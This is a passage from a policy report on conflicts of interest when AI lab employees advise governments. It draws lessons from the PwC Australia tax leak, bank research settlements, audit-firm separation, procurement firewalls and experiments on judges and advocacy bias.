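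In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda gave a different reason for ending the terms, blaming strict rules for a fall in research on smaller companies. He also mentioned European regulations, which changed how investors pay for research and might explain part of the fall. FINRA may loosen its research rules further, as it still listed "streamlining" them among its priorities in October 2026. Corwin and colleagues' data end in 2009, so their finding that bias disappeared at the 12 banks comes from a period when the stricter terms applied.

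### Britain's middle course

Britain chose a middle course between banning combined roles and relying on internal barriers. After several corporate failures, including the collapse of the construction company Carillion in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their business, and it published its principles for doing so in July 2020. Each firm kept its consulting arm but gave its audit practice separate leadership, governance and financial statements. Under the principles, payments to audit partners should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns.

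That last principle addresses the motive that an information barrier doesn't remove. If consulting profits can't raise an audit partner's pay, she has less reason to protect a consulting contract. But she remains a partner in the whole firm, and her future there may still depend on colleagues who want the contract. Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) objected that it made no sense to say audit must be separate without splitting up the firms.

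In 2022 the government promised to create a stronger regulator and to hold in reserve the power to split the firms completely. It has since dropped both plans, according to CPIA (2026), a British centre that studies auditing, so the separation remains voluntary.

In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025), the FRC reported that audit quality had improved since 2018 and welcomed the firms' separation of their audit practices. After the July 2026 review, a CPIA representative said the largest companies' audits had improved notably and credited almost a decade of investment and internal changes, including separation, according to The Accountant's *FRC's latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA* (2026).

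It is hard to tell how much of the gains came from the separation. The improvement began two years before the FRC published its principles. All four firms then separated at about the same time, so none can serve as a comparison, and smaller firms audit different kinds of company. When the FRC praised the firms' progress, its head of supervision also credited wider regulatory improvements, according to The Accountant.

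### Bans compared with managed conflicts

The American ban has the better evidence behind it, but that evidence does not show that only a ban can work. Bias also fell sharply at the 12 investment banks, which each kept both roles in one firm. Both reforms changed who could pay or reward the person giving the judgement. A rule that only limited what auditors and consultants, or analysts and bankers, could tell each other would have left those rewards in place.

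Managing a conflict takes more supervision than banning it. An inspector who finds an invoice for valuation work can see that an audit firm has broken section 201. To find out whether a banker has influenced an analyst, the inspector needs to know what they said to each other and why the analyst changed her mind. The settlement provided that supervision through chaperones and independent monitors. At banks outside the settlement, where regulators relied on general rules without chaperones or monitors, the bias hardly changed.

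Rules that manage conflicts have also been easier to loosen than the ban. The banks' conditions lasted 22 years and ended with the consent of the regulator that had imposed them, and Britain's proposed power to split the audit firms never became law. Section 201 has remained in force since 2002, even as the firms returned to consulting.

A ban does the least harm when a firm can sell its services to other clients and its audit client can hire another supplier. American audit firms had thousands of other companies to advise, and most companies could find another consultant. The remaining complaints come from multinationals that need one of four firms for the audit and often want to hire the other three for other work.

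## What has happened when governments took advice from employees of affected firms?

In 2013 the Australian Treasury asked tax specialists from private firms to help it design laws against profit-shifting, in which multinational companies record their profits in countries with low taxes. Each adviser signed a confidentiality agreement, but the Treasury did not exclude people whose firms advised those companies or require the firms to build internal information barriers. One adviser, Peter Collins, led PwC Australia's international tax practice. He passed the government's plans to colleagues, who used them to win clients.

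Collins is the closest known precedent for someone who advises a government while employed by an AI lab. He advised officials on rules that would affect his firm's business while still working there. Investigators obtained the emails, so the public record shows who leaked what and when.

### What Collins leaked

The Treasury's advisory group included accountants, lawyers, the tax directors of large companies and officials from the Australian Taxation Office. Collins and a fellow partner, Michael Bersten, attended its first meeting on 28 November 2013, according to PwC Australia's own account of the affair, *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023). Collins signed a confidentiality agreement on 11 December, in which he personally promised not to disclose the group's information or documents without approval. He signed two more, in April 2016 and February 2018, according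 to *PwC* (2023), the first report of an inquiry by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee.

One of the laws under discussion was the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, aimed mainly at large technology companies that sold to Australians but paid little tax in Australia. Companies that did not restructure in time risked having to pay the tax they owed plus interest and a penalty of up to 100%. Many would need new advice before the law took effect, so a tax firm could profit from knowing early what the law would contain and when it would start.

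In May 2015, a week before the government announced the law, PwC was already offering to help multinationals. While marketing this help, PwC partner Paul McNab revealed that Collins was helping a few Treasury officials, "behind the scenes", to draw up the options they would put to the government. He added that confidentiality agreements prevented Collins from discussing the work in detail. The agreements that were supposed to protect the Treasury became part of the sales pitch because they showed that Collins knew something valuable.

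The government then published a draft with a start date of 1 January 2016, but people speculated that the Treasury would delay it. On 5 August Collins confirmed the date in an email to two internal mailing lists. The same day McNab told at least one multinational that January remained likely and offered to chat about "various other updates". A second client also received the date. Maya's manager would have wanted the same information from her.

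Six weeks later, Collins attended a confidential meeting of the Board of Taxation, which advises the government on tax. He described it in an email to another partner and wrote, "No need to share this because all supposed to be secret". In January 2016 McNab reported that PwC had been aggressive in telling clients to act early, "heavily helped by the accuracy of the intelligence" that Collins had supplied. Tom Seymour, who ran the tax practice and later became the firm's chief executive, praised the partners' "strategic thinking and market hustle".

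The Senate committee reported that the project brought in at least A$2.5 million in its first stage and put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. PwC denies that Australia lost any tax. It says its partners appear to have designed the tax structures from the public draft of the law, not from confidential information. Two multinationals adopted a structure that the Tax Office objected to, then replaced it with one the office accepted. Jeremy Hirschhorn, the office's second commissioner, agreed that Australia had not lost money.

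The leak seems to have harmed rival tax firms more than it harmed the public. PwC's defence does not address this. Rival firms could read the same draft, but they had no one to tell them the rumours of a delay were wrong.

### Leaks by people who meant to help

PwC found that several other partners had shared confidential papers. Some seem to have done it to give the government better advice. Bersten and a third partner, Pete Calleja, forwarded draft OECD reports to colleagues who had signed no confidentiality agreement, apparently to collect their comments for the Treasury. In 2017 an unnamed partner did the same with papers from a government taskforce on undeclared business.

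A government that appoints an adviser from a large firm often hopes to benefit from what her colleagues know too. A strict confidentiality agreement stops her from consulting them, so even a conscientious adviser has a reason to break it. In that situation, a bank would bring the colleague inside the information barrier and record his name. The Treasury's agreements allowed disclosure with prior approval, which could have served the same purpose, but these partners forwarded the papers to colleagues who had not signed the agreements.

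The confidentiality rules also varied from one consultation to the next. For some, the Treasury required a signed agreement. For the meeting in September 2015, the Board of Taxation asked participants to keep their involvement confidential. In January 2017 the Treasury sent out a draft law and asked recipients to show it to only a few people in each organisation. PwC later found emails that might have broken a promise of confidentiality, but it could not always tell whether anyone had made such a promise.

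At least 63 current or former PwC partners and staff received an email containing confidential information about the anti-avoidance law. PwC argues that most could not have known it was confidential. That is plausible for the email about the start date, which went to two large mailing lists and did not say the information was secret. It is less plausible for the sharing as a whole. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025), which regulates Australian tax advisers, found that sharing such "intelligence" was widespread in Seymour's division, even though partners regularly wrote that the information was confidential and should go no further.

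### Signed promises without a barrier

PwC's general policy required partners to identify their own conflicts of interest. The firm had no procedure for partners who advised the government in confidence, and a spokesperson conceded in Accountants Daily's *Former PwC partner banned for sharing secret Treasury docs* that it should have had one. Partners did not have to tell the firm when they signed a confidentiality agreement, and the firm kept no register of the agreements, so its lawyers and risk managers did not know which colleagues held government secrets. Collins and Bersten did forward their unsigned forms to Seymour, but nobody seems to have noticed the conflict.

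The firm lacked almost every part of a bank's barrier, including a list of affected clients, a record of who had received the information and routine email checks. The case is therefore strong evidence that a signed promise can fail when the signer's firm profits from breaking it, but much weaker evidence about monitored barriers.

A good barrier would have made the mass emails harder to send and easier to catch, but it would not have removed the main conflict. Collins led the practice that sold advice on the laws he was helping to write. Even if he had told nobody, he would have known the start date whenever he spoke to a client.

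Ziggy Switkowski, a businessman whom PwC hired to review its culture, described strong pressure to use such an advantage. According to the second report of the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee, published in March 2024, his interviewees told him that "revenue is king" and that partners who beat their targets were promoted. Some of the partners responsible for managing risk spent up to 60% of their time on client work, so they too had a reason not to hinder sales.

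#### Did Collins also give biased advice?

Investigators concentrated on the leaks and learned much less about the advice. Michael O'Neill, chief executive of the Tax Practitioners Board, told senators that PwC had mixed private and public consultations in its messages so that its international network could influence the OECD's reforms. The Senate committee was also concerned that PwC had planned to influence or even undermine the Australian law.

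None of this shows that Collins gave the Treasury bad advice. A tax adviser with clients to protect might argue for a narrower law or stay quiet about a loophole, and Collins's emails to his colleagues would not necessarily reveal whether he did either. Finding out would require comparing what he told the Treasury with what independent specialists would have recommended, and the Senate's reports contain no such comparison.

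### How the leaks came to light

The public learned about the leaks in January 2023, more than seven years after Collins confirmed the start date. Several people at PwC and in the government had seen signs of them much earlier.

| Date | Who had a warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Seymour received two partners' unsigned confidentiality agreements | Nobody alerted the firm's lawyers or risk managers |
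| January 2016 | Seymour read that Collins had supplied "intelligence" | He congratulated the partners |
| Late 2017 | PwC's lawyers and risk managers found the email about the secret meeting | They questioned Collins but searched no further |
| Late 2017 | The Tax Office found hints of a breach in PwC's emails | It gave selected documents to the police in March 2018 |
| 2019 | The Tax Office raised its concerns with PwC | Risk managers wrongly believed that colleagues had settled the matter in 2017 |
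| July 2020 | The Tax Office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board | The Board opened an investigation in January 2021 |
| March 2021 | PwC's lawyers found that Collins had signed agreements | The firm took legal advice but did not fully investigate until May 2023 |

By April 2016, four months after the law took effect, the Tax Office had noticed PwC clients trying to get around it. Late that year it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms to look for tax avoidance. While reading PwC's internal emails, it came across signs that Collins had broken a promise to the Treasury.

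Secrecy laws then slowed the response, because they allowed the Tax Office to share details with the police and the Tax Practitioners Board but not with the Treasury, whose secrets had leaked. In October 2017 the Tax Office asked the Treasury for a copy of its standard confidentiality agreement, and later for the one Collins had signed, but it could express only general concerns. In February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury, when the Tax Office already suspected him of breaking an earlier one.

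The police and the Tax Office decided after about a year that they did not have enough evidence for a formal investigation. The government has since proposed letting the Tax Office and the Tax Practitioners Board tell the Treasury about suspected breaches of confidence. The Senate committee understood that the proposal would not address the limits on sharing information with the police, which had held up the first referral.

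PwC's own checks failed partly because its staff relied on Collins's word. In 2017 they asked him about the email describing the secret meeting, and he replied that he had not signed an agreement for it. That was apparently true, but he had signed one for the Treasury's group. Nobody looked for other agreements, and two years later the firm's risk managers treated the question as closed. The same weakness undermined the checks at Ares, where compliance staff left a director to judge whether his own information mattered.

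Seymour was chief executive when the Tax Practitioners Board began to investigate. He had run the tax practice when his partners sent the emails, and he had received some of them. Even so, he helped direct the firm's response, and PwC now blames part of the delay on his failure to step aside.

The regulator also had conflicts of interest. Two members of its board were former PwC partners who still received income from the firm. The board's chair later confirmed that the two attended a meeting with the Tax Office about the PwC investigation in September 2021 without disclosing a conflict.

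The Senate committee accused PwC of hiding documents from the Tax Office by wrongly claiming they were confidential legal advice. In 2022 a court rejected more than half of the firm's claims over some 15,500 documents. PwC says it never used such a claim to withhold a document that showed a breach of confidence, but the committee did not accept this. The emails that showed the breach did eventually reach the Tax Office, so the claims may have delayed the wider tax inquiry without concealing that evidence.

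On 2 May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of the emails, with names blacked out, after a senator asked the Tax Practitioners Board for more information. Until then PwC had said very little, and its chief executive, Seymour, had called the affair a "perception issue". He stood down six days after the emails were published. On 24 May the Treasury referred the matter to the police. In *Referral to the Australian Federal Police of the PwC-Collins matter*, Steven Kennedy, then the Treasury's most senior official, cited the number of people at PwC whom the emails had shown to be involved.

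The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone at PwC had objected to the leaks before 2023. The case came to light because the partners described what they were doing in emails that a government agency could compel the firm to hand over. If Collins had only mentioned the date in person, the Tax Office would still have noticed the tax schemes, but it would probably have had nothing to connect them to the Treasury's meetings.

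### The penalties

The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) cancelled Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. ASIC, Australia's financial markets regulator, banned him from financial services for eight years. In September 2025 the Board cancelled Seymour's registration and barred him from reapplying for four years. It found that he had failed to act with integrity and had allowed a culture of sharing secrets to develop. By October 2025 the Board had finished the nine cases that followed its first two sanctions, according to a news report reposted by amediadragon (2025).

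The regulator also ordered PwC to train its staff, keep a central register of confidentiality agreements and report on its progress every six months in 2023 and 2024. With these measures in place in 2013, the firm's risk managers would have known that Collins held government secrets, but the measures would not have revealed a conversation with a client.

The commercial consequences were much heavier. When the regulator announced its findings in January 2023, PwC had 188 contracts with the Australian government worth about A$507 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). In May 2023 the firm said it would "ringfence" its government business behind separate management, but within weeks it agreed instead to sell the business to an investment firm for A$1. The buyer renamed it Scyne Advisory, which was to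 take on about 1,750 staff.

PwC moved from promising a barrier to accepting structural separation in just over a month. Scyne works only for the public sector, and its chair says this gives it an advantage over firms that also have private clients. PwC agreed not to compete for most government work until November 2028, though it may still do some, such as audits.

PwC also agreed not to bid for federal work from April 2024, a pause that lasted until July 2025. The Department of Finance then decided to treat the firm like any other supplier. The department's *Estimates Brief* (2026) reported in February 2026 that PwC had won no contracts by competitive tender since that decision and that officials would monitor it until June 2027.

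The federal police investigation, Operation Alesia, was still open in August 2025, more than two years after the Treasury's referral. The police had told the Department of Finance that they were not investigating any current PwC partner. No one appears to have been charged.

The penalties look severe beside A$2.5 million in fees, but they came only after the emails became public. From 2015 to 2022, the partners who used the secrets had good reason to think they would never be punished. A lab employee who expects a leak to stay hidden would have the same weak incentive to keep secrets, however large the penalty.

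### McKinsey and the American drug regulator

*The Firm and the FDA*, by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), reported that at least 22 consultants at McKinsey had worked both for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and for makers of opioid painkillers, some of them at the same time. One of the companies was Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, a drug at the centre of the American opioid epidemic.

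The committee's staff also found that McKinsey had mentioned its work for the FDA when it sought business from opioid companies. As with PwC, access to the government helped to sell the firm's services. Even a barrier that stopped every confidential document would leave this advantage in place, because a drug company may pay for consultants who understand how the regulator thinks.

McKinsey denied having a conflict, saying it had advised the FDA on administration and operations, and never on regulatory policy or particular drugs. If so, its consultants had few chances to steer a decision about OxyContin directly. But the way a regulator organises its safety work can affect every company it supervises, so operational advice can be biased too.

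In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department. Most of the case concerned its advice to Purdue on selling more OxyContin. The civil part also covered an allegation that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA about conflicts of interest arising from its work for both the FDA and Purdue. Because McKinsey settled, no court ruled on that allegation. The firm apologised for its work for Purdue, and a former senior partner admitted destroying records.

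The public evidence about McKinsey shows that the same people worked for both sides and that the firm used the connection to attract clients, but it does not show that the FDA made a particular decision because a consultant had slanted her advice. Disclosure would at least have let the FDA ask for different consultants.

### Where American procurement law trusts a firewall

American procurement law covers conflicts of interest among firms that advise government agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from companies that lose government contracts, has sorted these conflicts into three kinds since its 1995 ruling on a complaint by Aetna Government Health Plans, a health insurer.

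- **Unequal access to information:** a firm learns something confidential while working for the government, such as a rival's prices, and could use it to win another contract.
- **Impaired objectivity:** a firm has to give the government a judgement that affects its own interests, for example by assessing its own product.
- **Biased ground rules:** a firm helps to write the requirements for a contract that it could later bid for, and could write them to suit itself.

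The GAO accepts that a firewall can cure unequal access to information. If one team at a software company sees a rival's prices and another team writes the bid, the company gains nothing as long as the teams do not communicate. The contracting agency still has to check that the firewall is real.

It generally does not accept a firewall as a cure for impaired objectivity. If an agency hires the software company to test several products, including the company's own, the testers still know who pays them, even if they work separately from the sales staff and never speak to them.

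Biased ground rules raise the same difficulty. An engineer who writes the requirements already knows what her employer sells. A firewall could stop her from sending the draft to the sales team early, but not from including a feature that only her employer offers.

Agencies therefore use other remedies for these two conflicts. They can bar a company that wrote the requirements from bidding for the work. They can also give the affected task to an independent subcontractor who answers to someone else, a remedy the GAO has sometimes accepted. Agencies may also waive the rules, so even a serious conflict does not always stop a contract.

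These rulings are legal judgements about risk. The GAO does not measure how often firewalled testers favour their employers, and usually considers only whether the agency's own assessment was reasonable. Its reasoning still matches the evidence from audit firms and investment banks, where bias fell after reforms that changed people's rewards.

The rules apply to companies with government contracts, so they would not directly cover an individual who joined an advisory panel. By analogy, a firewall might address the risk that Maya's lab would learn the panel's secrets. It would not address her judgement on whether outside testers should examine her employer's models, or her part in writing rules that the lab must follow.

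Congress named all three kinds of conflict in a December 2022 law and told officials to define them more clearly in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Officials proposed new text in January 2025, and in April President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation. The GAO's main rulings on firewalls predate that rewrite. The rewrite cannot repeal the 2022 law, so the three categories remain in statute.

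### Connected insiders during the bank rescue

The PwC and McKinsey cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how common such problems are. *Political Connections and the Informativeness of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and colleagues, 2020) studied directors and executives of leading American financial institutions during the 2007 to 2009 crisis, when the Treasury rescued banks by investing public money in them under the Troubled Asset Relief Program.

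Some of these insiders had political connections, for example through work for a banking regulator or the Treasury. The researchers tested whether the connected insiders' trades in their own companies' shares predicted later price movements better than other insiders' trades did.

The connected insiders' trades were the better predictors during the months when the government was handing out the money. The link was strongest for people with recent, direct connections. Connected insiders also traded unusually in the 30 days before their bank received its money, and the direction of those trades predicted the market's reaction to the news.

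The timing makes general skill a weaker explanation, and the importance of recent connections also suggests that access mattered. But a former regulator might have predicted the Treasury's decisions from experience, without a tip. Banks with well-connected directors may also have differed from other banks in ways that affected their share prices.

The insiders in the study also differ from dual-role advisers. Many of their connections came from earlier jobs, and they could profit by trading their own shares, which leaves a dated record. The study does not measure whether anyone gave the government biased advice. It does suggest that the PwC partners were not the only people to turn closeness to government into private gain, and that people can get valuable information through an ordinary-looking connection even when no one has signed an agreement or sent an email.

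## Can one person keep two roles apart?

Peter Collins deliberately broke a written promise to keep the Australian Treasury's plans away from his tax practice. Even an honest adviser in his position would have had no barrier except the one in his own mind. Poser opens his article on information barriers with Pooh-Bah, an official in *The Mikado* who is both Private Secretary and Chancellor of the Exchequer. Pooh-Bah urges lavish spending as Private Secretary, promises thrift as Chancellor, and crosses the stage so that the Chancellor can't overhear him.

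When one person holds both roles, the barrier is her promise not to use or pass on in one role what she learns in the other, and to judge fairly no matter who pays her. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people can ignore what they know and set loyalty aside.

### Judges who have seen too much

Judges' work requires them to ignore some things they know. In a trial without a jury, a judge may read a document, rule it inadmissible, and then decide the case as if she had never seen it. American courts generally presume that judges can do this.

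Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested that presumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, using 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. The judges decided short invented cases. For each case, some judges read only the permitted evidence, while others also read something the law required them to ignore.

In one case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had agreed over breakfast to credit him as a producer. Some of the judges also read a private conversation in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the judges who had not read the conversation, 56% found for the consultant, compared with 29% of those who read it and ruled it inadmissible.

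| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in failed settlement talks | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in failed settlement talks | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| The consultant's admission to his lawyer | 56% found for him | 29% found for him |
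| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence 78 months | Average sentence 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | 24% thought the search justified | 28% thought the search justified |
| A confession that police obtained illegally | 18% convicted | 21% convicted |

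Five kinds of forbidden information seem to have changed the judges' decisions, although the effect of the fraud convictions was weak enough that it could be due to chance. In the settlement case, a few very large awards inflate the averages. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand.

The comparison with the consultant's admission leaves out judges who ruled that the court could use the admission. Including them makes little difference. Of all 36 judges who read the conversation, 10 (28%) found for the consultant.

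The judges might have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to because they wanted a just result. That could explain the consultant's case, since he had admitted that his claim was false. It doesn't explain the settlement case well, because a lawyer's earlier request for a small sum is hardly a just reason to award a man less for losing his arm.

Wistrich and colleagues found no sign that longer service made judges better at ignoring what they knew. The judges' average length of service ranged from 7 to 14 years across the conferences. Some judges seem to have recognised the problem. Several wrote on the questionnaire that they would step aside from the consultant's case, and one added a box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

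#### Where the judges succeeded

The judges barely reacted to the results of the search or to the illegal confession. The confession would have been hard to ignore because the defendant described where the robber had dropped his mask and gun, which the police had not told him.

Neither result rules out a smaller influence. Wistrich and colleagues calculated that their search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a 30-point difference between the groups, but only a 57% chance for a 20-point difference and 21% for a 10-point difference. An effect as large as the one in the consultant's case would probably have shown up.

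The researchers offered several explanations. Judges may have used rules of thumb, such as refusing to approve any search that rests only on an officer's claim to have smelled drugs. Judges who knew of a defendant's confession may also have compensated by demanding stronger proof from the remaining evidence. The researchers also noted that higher courts closely review decisions on searches and guilty verdicts but seldom overturn a damages award or an acquittal. Judges may take more care when someone is likely to check their reasoning, though the researchers acknowledge that seven cases are too few to test this.

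### True secrets are harder to ignore

Researchers have studied jurors much more than judges. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Even when a judge told jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence, it had a small but consistent effect on verdicts in the direction it pointed. Jurors complied better when the judge gave them a reason.

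How well people disregard information seems to depend a great deal on why they are told to disregard it. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave college students a weak murder case. Without a recording of the defendant's incriminating phone call, 24% convicted him, compared with 79% when the recording was included. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had made it illegally, 55% still convicted, but the rate returned to 24% when the judge excluded it because nobody could make out the words.

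A second experiment followed the same pattern. Students who heard unflattering gossip about a teaching assistant rated her niceness at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 9.3 among students who had heard nothing. The rating was 6.7 when the gossip's source then said she shouldn't have told them, and 8.1 when the source said she had been thinking of someone else.

People can largely discard information they believe is wrong, but they have more trouble discarding information that is true and merely off limits, such as government secrets. Maya cannot tell herself that the start date she read in the panel's papers is unreliable.

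Newer research gives more reason to think instructions can work. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) reports two randomised trials of a package of four techniques. The researchers made mock jurors suspicious of the evidence, gave them a substantive reason to ignore it, had them commit to ignoring it, and asked them to advise future jurors. Jurors who received the whole package convicted less often than those who received only the usual instructions.

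A government could adapt some of these techniques to train its advisers, but it could not make them suspicious of its own accurate documents. A lower conviction rate can also mean that jurors have overcorrected. In some earlier experiments, they became more lenient than people who had never heard the evidence. If Maya overcorrected, she might oppose a faster release because she knew that the date favoured it, and the secret would still affect the lab's plans.

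### The curse of knowledge

Suppose Maya's manager asks whether to hurry the release, and she tries to answer as she would have if she had not joined the panel. She then has to predict the judgement of someone who knows less than she does, a task Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber studied in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989).

In one experiment, researchers asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an investment report and past results. They later gave other students the same material plus the actual 1980 earnings, and asked them to guess the first group's average prediction. The second group should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had not seen them.

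The researchers measured the error with a number, *w*:

*w* = (informed person's guess − outsiders' prediction) ÷ (true figure − outsiders' prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3 a share and the true figure was $4. An informed student who correctly guessed $3 would have a *w* of 0. If she guessed $3.50, her *w* would be 0.5, and if she guessed $4, assuming that everyone knew what she knew, it would be 1.

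The informed students' guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, even though the researchers paid them $1 for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Telling some of them the right answer after every guess did not help. Students who had not seen the actual earnings did the same task without bias, which suggests that the extra knowledge caused the error.

Two groups of nine students traded an asset that paid out the earlier group's average prediction, so anyone who overestimated that prediction risked losing money. Their bias was about half that of the students who only guessed. An adviser working out what she would have thought without her lab's confidential information has no market to correct her, and she never learns the right answer.

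These groups were small and the rewards were low, so someone with a career at stake might try harder. But the students were already trying to ignore what they knew, and they still overestimated how much outsiders could work out. Maya could likewise persuade herself that any competent person in the industry would have guessed the date.

### Loyalty without a secret

A person can also be biased towards her employer when she knows no secrets. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people who had argued for one side could then judge impartially.

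In one experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own clients on the price. Each agent then wrote a private estimate of the company's value, which only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors, which was $14 million.

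Private valuations averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' agents and $9.8 million among the buyers' agents. All the agents had a reason to be accurate, so they probably believed their estimates.

The buyers' agents also greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. On average they thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a further experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

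The researchers varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with more work. The type of pay made no reliable difference to their private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. An adviser who sold all her shares in a lab might therefore still lean towards it. But the experiment is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because it had about nine agents for each combination of role and pay.

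The agents had also argued for a client only minutes before they gave their private estimates. In the further experiment, agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. An engineer who had never argued her lab's case to anyone might be less biased than these agents, but Maya runs the lab's tests and has probably defended its methods many times.

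Professionals showed a similar but smaller effect. Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, and asked them to imagine working either for the company concerned or for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of auditing experience made no difference. The auditors were already on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form that mentioned bias.

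In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This fits the audit studies that linked consulting for a client to later restatements of its accounts.

#### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser's advice more biased, even though disclosure is meant to help listeners discount it. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who could inspect it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Those who gained from high guesses exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they knew that the guessers had been told about their incentive.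 The guessers discounted the advice too little to make up for this, so disclosure left them worse off.

The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. Ismayilov and Potters, however, concluded from a similar experiment in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Neither experiment closely resembles a government panel, whose other members may know enough to challenge a conflicted colleague. Still, both experiments give reason to doubt that disclosure alone would correct her advice.

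### Training and sanctions

Many doctors, lawyers and civil servants handle secrets every day without trouble. They learn to keep them and can lose their careers if they don't. A government could train its AI advisers in the same way and punish those who break the rules.

Training and sanctions are a good answer to the risk of deliberate leaks. An adviser who forwards a draft rule to her manager chooses to do it, so training can teach her that it is wrong and the threat of punishment can deter her. The experiments don't cast doubt on this, because the researchers tested whether people could ignore what they knew, not whether they could keep it secret. Training and sanctions still fail sometimes. Pawan Passi of Morgan Stanley tipped off investors for years despite having taken the bank's annual training.

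The ability to keep secrets is less protection against using them by accident. Maya might never mention the date and still recommend an earlier release because of it, without noticing why the idea appealed to her. Few professionals who keep secrets well face this problem. A doctor who knows that a patient is seriously ill doesn't usually set the price of that patient's life insurance. When a lawyer moves to a new firm and knows secrets relevant to one of its cases, the rules on screens keep her off that case, however honest she is.

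Sanctions have even less effect on biased advice. Much of the harm from conflicts of interest comes from unintentional bias in well-meaning people, according to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*. If Maya sincerely believes labs should test their own models, she breaks no promise by saying so. Training might teach her to expect bias, but the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments knew their roles had influenced them and still corrected too little.

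Outside scrutiny may help more. According to an article in Scientific American, accountability can reduce bias when other people can observe the results and expect accuracy. This fits the suggestion that judges take more care when a higher court may review their decisions. The rest of the panel can ask Maya to defend her arguments against outside testing. Nobody outside the lab is likely to question her advice on when to release a model, so scrutiny would do less to stop her from using the government's secrets in that advice.

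Answering to someone can also make bias worse. Moore and colleagues point out that people's judgements tend to shift towards the known preferences of those they answer to. Maya answers to the panel two days a week, but she also answers to the lab, which controls her salary and her next promotion.

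## Which lessons from banks, law firms and auditors apply to AI advisers?

On the panel, Maya would learn several things that her lab could use. The most obvious is the date the testing rules start. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 million a day, and the government's tests will take two months. If the lab learns the date early enough to release the model just before the rules start, it avoids a delay worth up to $300 million in sales. The pass mark is useful too, because engineers who know it can train a model to score just above it without making the model any safer.

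If officials also discuss what they plan to buy, Maya may learn which tasks they want AI to do and roughly what they would spend. Her lab could then start building the product months before its rivals hear about the contract. For a contract as large as the Army's $823 million deal with Palantir, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would add about $8 million in expected revenue.

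The monetary value of test results that rival labs share in confidence is harder to estimate. They show where a competing model fails and perhaps when it will be ready. Maya's lab could use them to time its own launch or win over the rival's customers. If the results describe how the rival fixed a problem, they could also save her lab's researchers months of work.

### How the settings compare

Banks, law firms and audit firms guard different secrets under different conditions, so only some of their lessons apply to a panel like Maya's.

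| | Banks | Law firms | Audit firms | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of misuse | Dated trades | Usually none | Restated accounts, sometimes years later | Usually none |
| How long secrets stay valuable | Days or weeks | Often years, until the dispute ends | Until the company publishes its results | Usually months, until the rule or model is public |
| Who holds them | The deal team and outside advisers | The case team | The audit team, sometimes consultants | The panel and its officials |
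| Who can check both sides | Compliance staff and regulators | The firm, and a court if a former client sues | The firm and its inspectors | Nobody, in the arrangements published so far |
| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison in the US | Removal from the case, professional discipline | Lawsuits, regulators' sanctions | In the US, from losing the post to five years in prison |

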